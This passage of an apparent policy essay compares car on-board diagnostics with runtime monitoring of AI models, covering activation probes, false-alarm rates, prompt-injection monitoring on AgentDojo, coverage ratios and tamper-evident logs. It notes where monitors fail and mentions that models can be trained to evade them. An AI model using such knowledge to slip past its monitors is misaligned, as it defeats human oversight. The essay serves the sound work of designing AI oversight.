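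These models are very small by current standards, and trivia mistakes are a different problem from weapons requests. Still, a rule that required probes for factual errors would probably mandate a signal that takes more resources to produce and works less well than a simpler one. The probe's main advantage is that it can give a warning before the model writes its first token, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.63 on Qwen2.5-7B.

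Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested something narrower. In one task, a user describes a personal conflict and hints at the verdict they want. The monitor has to predict whether the hint changed the model's answer. One version of the monitor used activations from the original conversation. The others used activations from the same model after the researchers had paraphrased the conversation, pasted it into a single message or added a new instruction at the start. (The monitors were small sets of extra trained weights, so they were more powerful than a linear probe.)

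With the original activations, the monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, at most 0.014 above the best alternative. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC more, to between 0.87 and 0.91, so the exact words matter. Every version used the monitored model itself, so the study doesn't show that an outsider with only the text could do as well.

The most useful finding for an interface designer is that Oldfield and colleagues could replay the exact text through the model later and get nearly the same results as from the live run. To let investigators compute probe scores later, a provider would therefore need to keep the conversations and the exact model, but not a million numbers per token. Keeping the conversations creates a privacy problem, however.

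### Moving a probe to another model

Each activation is a position in a long list, and training determines what each position represents. Nothing makes position 812 represent the same thing in two companies' models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and equally long lists.

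Their workaround is to describe each request by how it relates to a shared set of examples. For safety monitoring, they ran the same 600 prompts through each model and measured the angle between a new request's activations and those of each prompt. This gives 600 numbers per request, and each has the same meaning on every model. The 40th number, for example, always measures the angle to prompt 40. A probe trained on these numbers from one model can run on another without new labels.

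On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained directly on the target model. Safety monitoring results on new model families varied much more, with AUROCs from 0.575 to 0.876. The lowest figures are the least certain, because the newer models gave few unsafe answers to test on. In predicting whether a math solution would be correct, a transferred probe scored about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model scored about 0.78, so the transferred probe missed information that was available in the model.

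A common set of reference prompts might eventually make probes usable across different models, as the standard connector made scan tools usable across different cars. A method that works well on one model but barely beats chance on another is not ready to be required by regulation.

### Probes that go stale

A probe can also stop fitting the model it was trained on after that model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then updated the models. The 2,520 test cases covered four kinds of probe and twelve kinds of update.

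Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, did little harm to the probes. Depending on the method, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, they had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged cases by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which needed no new labels.

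That is encouraging, but Duan measured both damage and repair by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same while many more harmless requests cross the threshold. Shire and Kim tested for this by setting each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then keeping it fixed while replacing the model with a later version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected fell from 74% to 37%.

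AUROC moved by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, and all would have passed Duan's criteria. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine comparisons, mostly between raw base models and their chat-tuned versions. That is a bigger change than a routine update, so these figures probably overstate how often a normal release would shift the false-alarm rate this much. Shire and Kim also tried the kind of realignment Duan recommends. It preserved AUROC, but one form left the false-alarm rate well off target in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target in all nine comparisons in that group.

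The repair takes little effort, but someone has to do it after each update. A probe can become badly inaccurate as soon as the provider ships a new version, whereas a car's catalyst monitor ages gradually with the car.

### Raw scores, error rates or alarms

A rule requiring every provider to return its raw probe score would be the simplest to write, but the scores would be close to useless for comparing models. In the three-number example, doubling *w* and *b* leaves every token in the same order but raises the score of 0.82 to 0.95. Engineers routinely make choices that have this effect, such as how strongly the fitting program penalizes large weights. Results vary even when the training procedure is fixed, which is why Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on a validation set.

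Requiring scores to be true probabilities would not help much either, because the correct probability depends on the provider's customers as well as on the request. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on training data that is half harmful, so that 0.82 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 that a request is harmful. At a provider where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 4.5 to 999, or a probability of less than half a percent.

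Error rates on a shared test set are a better basis for a standard. Cunningham and colleagues already compare their own classifiers this way. They set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and count how many attacks get through. The comparison works even when one classifier is a probe and another is a separate language model. A regulator could use the same procedure across companies by sending test requests and recording which ones raise an alarm, without seeing any activations.

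The difficulty is the test set. Wu and Wei found that on several public safety datasets, probes score almost perfectly after training on just 32 examples, often because particular words reveal the answer. They built harder sets from pairs of examples that differ only in the part that determines the label. In one pair, a user asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and in the harmless version the user asks about stage money. An official test would need pairs like these, plus long documents, conversations of several turns and any other inputs that have made probes fail before. Part of the test would have to stay secret, or companies would train on it.

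A single pass mark for all models would also favor larger ones. On Wu and Wei's test of whether a statement is true, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Doubling a model's size cut the error by 24% in one model family and by 7% in another. Results from smaller models predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A regulator could perhaps question a company when its probe does much worse than results from its smaller models would suggest.

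California faced a similar choice with the catalyst monitor. The ratio of 0.75 in the regulator's sample specification applies to one monitor design and doesn't need to match another maker's. The makers shared the emission level at which the monitor had to react and the code P0420. The comparison is limited because harm has no unit like the grams per mile used for hydrocarbons. People have to label the test cases, and they disagree. Wu and Wei's scaling trend was least regular for policy violations, and they suspect this is because those labels mix human votes, listed categories and judgments by language models. Researchers have also shown that training can make models evade monitors of this kind, so error rates from a cooperative model are probably a best case.

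Standardizing only the alarm would be easiest for the person reading it, who wants to know whether something is wrong and what to do next, but each company would still decide where harm begins. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, block some requests that are probably fine, as a precaution. Anthropic calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so someone looking for well-known software vulnerabilities might trigger an alarm on Fable 5 but not on its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 also has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which a few vetted partners can use with the relevant safeguards lifted. The same request can therefore produce identical activations in both models but trigger an alarm only on Fable 5.

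The interface should probably expose alarms, and the provider should publish the error rates behind them. Each alarm would name a category from a common list, the stage that raised it, and the versions of the model and the monitor. For each combination of versions, the provider would report false alarms and misses on the shared test set, at the threshold it actually uses and separately for short and long inputs. The provider would repeat the test after any update to the model. AUROC could appear alongside these figures but shouldn't replace them, because it hardly changed in the comparison where Shire and Kim saw the false-alarm rate rise from 1% to 15%.

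Raw probe scores could stay with the provider, for engineers and for investigators who know how that probe works. Anomaly scores should probably stay there too. They could help a provider decide which exchanges a person should review, including those with kinds of misuse that no labeled example covers. As a public alarm, they would mostly flag unusual customer requests.

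## Turning a score into a fault code

A probe alarm means only that a score crossed a threshold at one moment. A car's fault code means more, because the regulator has tied the threshold to an amount of pollution, and the warning light usually turns on only after the monitor has detected the same fault twice. Anyone drafting an AI rule has to decide how much of that procedure would apply to AI models.

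### How a car makes a code

For many parts, California's rule puts the threshold at 1.5 times the emission standard. (The 1.75 in Lyons's catalyst example is one of several other multiples.) If the standard is 0.05 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, the monitor has to react by the time a worn part pushes emissions to 0.075 grams. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The monitor finds a fault, and within ten seconds the computer stores a pending code. The warning light stays off.
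2. The computer saves a freeze frame with the engine speed, load, coolant temperature and other readings from that moment.
3. The same monitor runs again on a later drive. If it finds the fault again, the code becomes confirmed and the light comes on. If it finds nothing, the computer erases the pending code.
4. The light goes off after three drives in a row in which the monitor ran and found no fault. The code stays in memory for longer, so a mechanic can still look it up.

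Under the definitions in the California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Regulation Order*, a driving cycle normally runs from engine start to engine shutoff, and a fault is confirmed "typically on the second driving cycle".

The second drive filters out random errors. If a monitor raises a false alarm by chance on one drive in 100, the probability of false alarms on two given drives in a row is 1 in 10,000. But a corroded sensor gives the same wrong reading on both drives, so the computer confirms a fault that isn't there.

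A car can check for a suspected fault again on the next drive, because a worn catalytic converter will still be worn tomorrow. A hosted AI model has no obvious equivalent of the next drive, since the next conversation usually comes from a different person who wants something else. The car's procedure would suit lasting conditions, such as a filter that someone has switched off. A single suspicious conversation has to be checked again by a different method.

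### A limit without grams per mile

A threshold of "1.5 times the standard" requires a standard, and AI has no agreed quantity on which to base one. A regulator could count harmful answers per million, but one answer that helps somebody grow a pathogen matters more than thousands of rude ones.

Error rates on a shared test set could fill part of the gap. Suppose a provider certifies that its monitor misses 10% of test attacks. The rule could require a fault code once the monitor misses 15%, which is 1.5 times the certified rate, the same multiple used for cars. This would limit how far the monitor may deteriorate without anyone having to say how much harm is acceptable. But it only works if results on the test set predict what happens in real use.

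*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that test results for deep learning models don't carry over to untested situations. Its main comparison is with the crash test. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed. One test covers many future crashes because a causal theory connects them. Drug trials rely on theory in a similar way, for example when researchers choose patients by weight because weight affects how the body handles a dose.

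Nobody has a theory like that for a neural network, which can use any pattern in its training data that works. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on six requests, three dangerous and three safe. All three dangerous requests contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A model that had learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would pass, but would then answer a child who asked for "instructions for building a bomb". They argue that a bigger test doesn't solve this, because developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, which fits the models to the quirks of the test. They recommend that a person approve every decision in high-risk uses, however well the model scores.

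They also anticipate the objection that cars and drugs surprise regulators too. They answer that scientists correct their theory when a drug surprises them, but that deep learning has no theory to correct.

The best reply is probably that random sampling can partly substitute for a theory. Pollsters don't need to know why people vote as they do to estimate a result from 1,000 interviews. Similarly, a provider could draw harmless conversations at random from its own traffic, measure how often the monitor raises an alarm, and put a reliable upper limit on the alarm rate for the rest of that traffic. A runtime interface also keeps measuring after release, so less depends on one prediction.

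The condition is that future cases come from the same source as the sample. Traffic changes, and attackers change their methods on purpose.

### High AUROC, no detections

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested such guarantees in practice, using monitors that read activations. Gao set each monitor's threshold on harmless calibration cases so that false alarms should stay below 5% or 10%, then applied the thresholds unchanged to new cases.

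The most relevant of the four experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, received a tool result containing a planted instruction. Just before the agent's next step, the monitor predicted whether the agent would follow it. Gao ran each case ten times, because a real system may retry a task, and counted a false alarm if any of the safe attempts set off the monitor.

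| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting | Actual false alarms at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Whether the agent obeys a planted instruction, main monitor | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| The same, secondary monitor | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% |
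| Whether a web agent's task fails | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | None |

(The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with the text, and the 0.922 is for single attempts rather than whole cases.)

A simple example reproduces the secondary monitor's result. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every bad case, and the other 92 score lower than every bad case. A random bad case then scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms must be higher than some of those eight harmless scores, and therefore higher than every bad score. The monitor then catches no bad cases, even though it ranks cases well overall.

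AUROC can fall even when a monitor improves at a given setting. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to concentrate on low false-alarm rates, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. This is only an illustration, because Gao retrained the monitor after seeing the test results, and the same approach made detection worse at the 5% setting.

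The test also had only 38 bad cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, so the paper labels it "support-insufficient". Zero detections out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, which would still make a poor alarm. The models are small and AgentDojo covers one kind of attack, so these results don't prove that activation monitors fail in general. They clearly helped in the first two experiments. At the 5% setting, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%.

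The false-alarm figures are more troubling for the statistical reply to Stanovsky and colleagues. Gao had set the main monitor's 10% threshold on 100 harmless cases, with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. On the test, 14 of 75 harmless cases raised an alarm, or 18.7%. A version that also used the text reached 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result this bad for the main monitor would have had a probability below 0.2%. They came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the guarantee.

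A single overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% setting, a text-only monitor's false alarm rate averaged 2.7%, but all of the false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14%.

### Counting chances and counting cases

A rule that limits false alarms to 5% has to specify 5% of what. An agent may make hundreds of model calls in one job, and each is another chance for a false alarm.

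If the false-alarm rate is 5% per call, a harmless call passes quietly with probability 0.95. Ten independent calls all pass quietly with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. The probability of at least one false alarm in the task is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401, or 40.1%.

If a monitor raises an alarm on 5% of calls and the calls are independent, 64.2% of twenty-call tasks will have at least one alarm. If the calls aren't independent, the share of ten-call tasks with an alarm can range from 5%, when the same tasks set off the monitor on every call, to 50%, when no task sets it off more than once. Keeping that share at 5% with independent calls would require an alarm rate of about 0.5% per call.

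In Gao's data, the result depends heavily on the unit. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor caught 5% of bad cases with ten attempts per case, but 36% with one attempt per case and a recalculated threshold. The 36% figure comes from only 14 bad cases, but a company free to choose its unit could choose a flattering one.

How many harmless cases someone needs before promising a 5% limit is also a short calculation. Take *m* independent harmless cases, set the threshold at the highest score among them, and raise an alarm only above it. This goes wrong if more than 5% of all harmless cases score above the threshold. For that to happen, every one of the *m* cases must have missed the top 5% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95^*m*. To be 95% confident, that probability has to be at most 0.05:

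0.95^*m* ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

At least 59 cases are therefore necessary, or 29 for a 10% limit. Gao's web-agent experiment had only 23 cases, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. A careless reader could have reported this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

A 5% limit is far too loose for a chatbot with millions of users. A 0.1% limit takes 2,995 cases by the same formula, rather than 59. The cases must also be independent, so 59 messages from one conversation would count as closer to one case. The test doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor catches.

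### Ten million conversations

Harmful conversations are so rare that most alarms from even a good monitor are false. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 80% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but a real monitor with these rates would be respectable.

The monitor catches 80 harmful conversations and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so 0.8% of its 10,080 alarms are real. If a second check, with the same error rates and fully independent of the first, examined only those alarms, it would keep 64 of the 80 real ones (80%) and 10 of the 10,000 false ones (0.1%).

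| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 20 |
| Both checks, independent | 64 | 10 | 86% | 36 |
| Both checks, if a tenth of the false alarms recur | 64 | 1,000 | 6% | 36 |

A car's pending and confirmed codes rely on this arithmetic, and every row except the last strongly supports copying it. Two checks on the same conversation would not be independent. The nursing student's vaccine question, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with a request to strengthen a virus, which could mislead both a probe and a text classifier. If one company trained both on the same labeled examples, they would also share any mistakes the labelers made.

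The two checks also miss some of the same attacks. For example, a request disguised as fiction may get past both. The first check probably catches the more obvious attacks, so the second might confirm more than 64 of the 80. That would add at most 16 conversations, while the extra false alarms could number in the thousands.

A second check is more useful when it relies on different evidence from the first, such as the log of what an agent's tools did, the account's history, or a person's judgment. Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its trial, which would be 5,000 flags in 10 million exchanges. If harmful exchanges were as rare as in this example, at most 2% of those flags could be correct.

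A provider can measure the false alarm rate on its ordinary traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless. But harmful conversations are so rare that only about one in ten random samples of 10,000 conversations would contain any. The detection rate therefore has to be measured with test attacks, so the estimate again depends on whether those attacks resemble real ones.

### A sample code

In P0420, the car's code for a weak catalyst, the P stands for powertrain and the 0 marks a code that all makers share. An AI code could follow the same pattern, with M for misuse. This one is hypothetical, as are all its values:

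| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | M0310, suspected request for help making a biological weapon |
| Status | Confirmed at 14:02:13, pending since 14:02:11 |
| Unit | One conversation, including retries |
| Raised by | Probe, then a classifier that reads the text and the tool-call log |
| Timing | Before the answer reached the user |
| Versions | Model 4.1, probe 17, classifier 9, threshold set 6 |
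| Scores | Probe 0.91 (threshold 0.86), classifier 0.77 (threshold 0.70) |
| Probe's false-alarm limit | 0.1% of harmless conversations, with 95% confidence, from 3,000 test conversations |
| Detection by both checks | 64% of short test attacks, 51% of long ones |
| Review history | Reviewers upheld 52 of the last 60 M0310 codes |
| Freeze frame | Sixth message, 2,140 tokens, English, web search on, all filters on, five earlier chances to alarm |
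| Evidence | Identifier of a sealed copy of the conversation |
| Action | Answer withheld, human review within 24 hours |
| Clearing | By a reviewer only |

Several of these fields come from a list of details that Gao thinks should accompany every claim about a monitor, including what the monitor predicts, when it reads the signal, what unit counts as one alarm, and how the threshold was set. The scores are for the provider's engineers.

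The review history is probably the most useful line for deciding what to do, because it reflects the provider's own customers rather than a test set. Sixty reviewed cases are enough to distinguish 86% from 6%.

The freeze frame records conditions known to change a monitor's accuracy, such as input length, and whether other safeguards were on at the time. It leaves out the conversation itself, but an investigator with authority to open the sealed copy could use that copy to recompute the score.

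Clearing codes is the part of the car's design that transfers worst. A person looking for weapons advice can easily send three harmless messages, whereas a faulty catalytic converter can't deliberately work properly for three drives. A code about a person's intentions therefore needs a reviewer to clear it, but clean runs could still clear a code for a technical condition, such as a filter that had stopped responding.

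### What an alarm should trigger

American regulators are currently arguing over that question for diesel trucks. Most new diesel trucks inject a urea solution called diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust, where it helps convert nitrogen oxides into less harmful gases. The fluid costs money and the engine runs just as well without it, so for nearly two decades EPA has relied on engines that lose speed or power when the fluid runs out, when someone has diluted it, or when the system detects tampering. The industry calls these cuts "derates".

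Under the older guidance, a truck could be limited to 5 mph four hours after the system detected a fault. The gentler rule EPA adopted in 2023 for 2027 engines limits a highway truck to 65 mph at first, 50 mph after 20 hours of driving and 25 mph after 164 hours.

In July 2026, EPA proposed dropping the mandatory cuts for new engines and using warnings instead. According to DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines* (2026), a 90-second sound would start three hours before the fluid tank runs dry or when it is 2.5% full, repeat 30 and 60 minutes after it is empty, and then play every hour. The truck would otherwise drive normally. Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) reports that EPA was still reviewing the proposal in mid-November.

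EPA's main reason is false alarms. Truckers and farmers had complained of sudden speed losses and shutdowns, and EPA promises in its fact sheet, *Proposed Rule* (2026), to make these "a thing of the past". In the formal notice, EPA adds that old wiring and corroded connectors can give wrong readings, and that frustrated owners may be tampering with the whole system to avoid the cuts. The headline $12 billion saving is a weaker argument for the warnings because the fact sheet attributes it to shorter warranties.

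NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), from eight environmental groups, cites a California survey in which failed sensors caused 37% of the power cuts, and argues that EPA should get the sensors fixed and keep the cuts. The groups also note that no driver has yet experienced the gentler 2023 schedule. EPA's evidence that warnings work is two studies of seat-belt reminders. But a seat belt is free and protects the person who buckles it, while a trucker who ignores the fluid warning saves money, and the pollution affects other people. *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, calls the plan "basically an honor system" that would put honest companies at a disadvantage.

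The size of the effect is uncertain. *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that EPA expects its proposal as a whole to raise nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks by 11.6% by 2055, but the agency said it could not project the effect of removing the power cuts. The California Air Resources Board (2026) tried to estimate that effect. It expects some drivers to fill the tank with water, which would raise a truck's emissions roughly a hundredfold. Assuming that tampering rises from 2% to 4.4% of heavy trucks, it estimates about 1,500 additional premature deaths in California from 2027 through 2050. The result depends heavily on the assumed 4.4%, but even a small share of trucks matters when each one's emissions rise that much.

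Some objections come from businesses that sell the fluid and would lose sales. Energy Marketers of America (2026) nevertheless takes a middle position, proposing to keep a modest, graduated cut and give EPA's recent guidance on longer repair times and better sensors a chance to work.

That middle position seems about right for trucks, and the reasoning behind it helps with AI. The more often an alarm is right, the stronger the response to it can be. In the 10-million-conversation example, cutting off everyone flagged by the first check would block 125 innocent users for each harmful one. Cutting off only those also flagged by an independent second check would block about one innocent user for every six harmful ones. A pending code should therefore trigger only another check, perhaps with the answer held back for a few seconds. A confirmed code could justify withholding the answer and sending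 the case to a reviewer, who should decide whether to close the account.

A warning shown only to the user would do little to stop deliberate misuse, because the user can ignore it, just as the trucker can ignore the buzzer. It would help with accidents, such as an agent misreading its instructions, because the user wants to know about those.

The slow timetable for trucks doesn't work for AI models either. A truck's pollution builds up hour by hour, so regulators can tighten its limits gradually over 164 hours. An answer that explains how to grow a pathogen does its damage once somebody reads it, and an agent can delete a database in a second. In such cases the pause has to come before the model answers or acts.

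The pause can still be narrow. California's definitions give the example of a cruise-control monitor that finds a fault and disables cruise control while the car keeps running. If the system is slow to detect the fault and reach its safe state, cruise control must stay off until the monitor runs again and finds the fault gone, or until somebody clears the fault with a scan tool. Similarly, if an agent's file-deletion requests trigger a confirmed code, the provider could disable file deletion and let the agent continue the rest of the job.

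## Recording that the monitor ran and which model was running

A provider that reports no fault codes for a month may have had no faults, but its monitors may have been off or an uncertified model may have been answering. Cars keep four records that help an inspector judge how far to trust an empty fault list, and AI systems could keep something similar to each.

### Clearing the memory before an inspection

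A scan tool can clear a car's fault codes and turn off the warning light, so a driver with a dead catalytic converter could use one just before an inspection. Inspectors can detect this from the car's readiness status, which shows whether each major monitor has finished its check since the memory was last cleared. After a reset, the inspector sees no fault codes but unfinished checks, and tells the driver to come back after some more driving.

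A driver can get around this, because inspection programs often accept one unfinished check. The driver clears the codes, drives until every monitor except the catalyst's has finished, and returns for inspection. Permanent fault codes prevent this. The California Code of Regulations defines a permanent code as a confirmed code stored in memory that keeps its contents when someone disconnects the battery. A scan tool can't erase the code, but the car does after the monitor has run again and found no fault.

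A new deployment of an AI system is equivalent to a cleared memory in a car. When a provider ships a new model version or changes a threshold, the monitor's earlier results may no longer apply. An AI readiness status would list each monitor and show whether it has passed a self-test since the last such change, for example by flagging 20 known harmful prompts and letting 1,000 harmless ones through. Until a monitor passes, its status would be "not complete". The test could take minutes, whereas a catalyst monitor can run only when the car reaches the right speed and temperature.

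The counterpart of a permanent code is a log that the provider's own staff can't edit undetected. The tracing tools in NovaFabric's survey lack this protection, but adding it is fairly simple. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and changing anything in the data almost certainly changes the hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry breaks the link to the next one. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) link their record of an AI agent's actions this way.

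The provider could still rewrite the whole chain from the altered entry onward. To prevent that, it could send the latest hash to the regulator once a day. A typical hash is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about anyone's conversations.

### How often a car checks itself

Readiness status shows only that a check has finished once. The car also calculates an in-use ratio, which is the number of trips on which the monitor could have found a fault divided by the number of trips that count toward the ratio.

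Under the California Air Resources Board's *Proposed 15-Day Changes to Proposed Title 13 Regulation Order*, a trip normally counts if the engine has run for at least ten minutes, with five minutes at 25 mph or more and 30 seconds of continuous idling, all below 8,000 feet and at 20°F or warmer. Some monitors have extra conditions, such as a cold start.

CARB's *Proposed Regulation Order, OBD II Regulation* (2021) lists the main minimums, which CARB kept when it adopted its amendments in 2022:

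| Monitor | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|
| Catalyst, oxygen sensors and most others | 0.336 |
| Cold-start checks, and fuel-vapor leaks through a 0.020-inch hole | 0.260 |
| Fuel-vapor leaks through a 0.040-inch hole, and the flow of vapor to the engine | 0.520 |

California and the federal government are in court over the state's newer emission rules. Until the court decides, some earlier diagnostic requirements still apply, according to CARB's *Proposal to Permanently Adopt the Emergency Vehicle Emissions Regulations* (2026). The main minimums are the same in both versions.

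The rule gives 0.336 without a derivation, but a short calculation suggests where it may come from. The warning light usually needs two detections, so the monitor has to run at least twice. If it runs on a random 33.6% of the trips that count, the probability of at least two runs in ten trips is

1 − 0.664¹⁰ − 10 × 0.336 × 0.664⁹ ≈ 0.90.

Someone who makes one such trip each working day would therefore have about a 90% chance of seeing the light within two weeks of a part failing.

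California also forbids makers from using the ratio as a condition for running the monitor. Otherwise, a maker could program the car to check often until the ratio reached 0.336 and then stop. The maker could also have the monitor run on the easiest trips, such as steady highway drives, and skip those on which a fault is harder to detect. The ratio is useful because it reflects how the monitor behaves in ordinary driving, which it would no longer do if the monitor responded to it.

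Two other parts of the design are worth copying. When several monitors check the same component, CARB lets the car report a single ratio, but it must be the lowest among them, so a monitor that always runs can't conceal one that rarely does. The car also keeps a general count of trips. If a fault disables a monitor, that monitor's own counters stop, so its ratio doesn't fall. The general count continues, and an inspector can compare it with the monitor's counters to see that the monitor missed some trips.

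In at least one case, makers can run a monitor less often if it is more sensitive. Under CARB's *Final Regulation Order*, the particle-filter monitor on a diesel car from model years 2026 to 2028 can either react at 17.5 milligrams per mile and reach a ratio of 0.336, or react at 10 milligrams per mile and reach only 0.150. An AI rule could offer a similar choice between a rough probe that runs on nearly everything and a slower, more accurate classifier that runs on less.

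### A coverage ratio for AI

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions in a month, where a session is one conversation or one agent's job. Its monitor checked 620,000 of them, so its coverage is 62%. The provider can raise that figure without checking a single extra session, by deciding that some of the others don't count:

| Sessions left out of the denominator | Sessions remaining | Coverage |
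|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 62.0% |
| 120,000 with one short message | 880,000 | 70.5% |
| Also 110,000 from customers whose contracts rule out monitoring | 770,000 | 80.5% |
| Also 70,000 through an API that the monitor doesn't support | 700,000 | 88.6% |
| Also 30,000 that were too long for the monitor | 670,000 | 92.5% |
| Also 50,000 in which the monitor crashed or timed out | 620,000 | 100% |

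By the last row, the exclusions have removed every case in which the monitor didn't run, so the ratio no longer measures how often it ran when it should have. Yet each exclusion sounds reasonable, and most resemble something in the car rule.

California, too, has used a denominator that raises the ratio. For several diesel checks, including some on the particle filter, CARB lets the denominator increase at most once every 500 miles. If a driver made 25 ordinary qualifying trips over that distance and the monitor ran on only one, its ratio would be 1.0 instead of 0.04. This may be fair for a check that needs unusual conditions, but the result isn't comparable with an ordinary ratio.

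The exclusion of short trips is especially unsuitable for AI. A car's monitor often needs a warm engine, so a part that goes unchecked on a short trip can be checked on the next long one. But a person can ask an AI model for help with a pathogen in one short message and never come back.

Measuring coverage by session can also hide the fact that most model calls went unmonitored. If the 70,000 sessions on the unsupported API are agent jobs with 100 model calls each, and all the other sessions have three calls, the monitor covers 1.86 million of 9.79 million calls, or 19%. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's misalignment monitoring already depends on which API the customer uses.

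The safest denominator for monitoring coverage is probably every session the provider billed or served for free, with a second figure for model calls. Providers already meter paid and free use, and paying customers have a reason to complain if the bill is wrong. The provider could list and explain its exclusions separately. The numerator should count only sessions that the monitor processed in full and in time to act. If several monitors are required, the headline figure should be the lowest coverage among them.

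A minimum of 0.336 would be far too low for most AI monitors. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of the harmful sessions it checks. If harmful sessions are spread evenly, it would detect about half of them with 62% coverage and about 27% with 33.6% coverage. The real shares could be lower, because people who know which API has no monitor may prefer it. Monitors for misuse should therefore cover nearly all sessions. A check for a lasting condition, such as a filter that has stopped responding, can run every few minutes on test prompts, much as a car checks its catalyst only on some trips.

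The ban on steering should also carry over. A provider shouldn't be able to run an expensive monitor on short, cheap sessions until it reaches the legal minimum and then switch it off for the rest of the month. Where a rule allows sampling, the provider should pick sessions at random.

### Labels and hashes

The car's fourth record identifies its software by a version label and a calibration verification number, which is a checksum calculated from the software's contents. The checksum is needed because a mechanic could change the software without changing the label. In heavy-duty vehicle inspections under the California Code of Regulations' *Vehicle Compliance Test Methods for OBD-Equipped Vehicles*, the number must match the one for the approved software.

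Reporting an AI model's version label takes almost no effort, but the label is only the provider's claim. A false label could still matter in court.

A hash of the weights is closer to the calibration verification number. The provider registers the hash when it certifies the model, and an inspector later calculates the hash of the file on a server. A match proves that the two files are identical. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes each time a machine loads it. Maintaining the register is a larger burden, because every legitimate update needs a new entry. Compressing the weights to save memory also changes the hash, even if the model's answers hardly change.

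The hash covers only the weights, and much of what a user experiences depends on other things. A provider can rewrite the model's standing instructions, raise a filter's threshold from 0.86 to 0.99 or turn the filter off without changing the hash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share their weights but can run with different safeguards, would presumably have the same hash.

Routing is a bigger gap, because most large services use software to decide which model gets each request. The certified weights could be on the server, with the correct hash, while a smaller model answers a third of the questions.

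To cover these parts, the provider could register a list of hashes, with one each for the weights, its own instructions, the filters, their thresholds and the routing rules. The regulator could then see which part had changed without reading its contents. The list wouldn't include the instructions that an airline adds to its own chatbot, so the airline would have to keep that record. Even a complete list would identify only the files that the provider shows the inspector, and it wouldn't prove that those files produced a particular answer.

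### Testing for a substitute from outside

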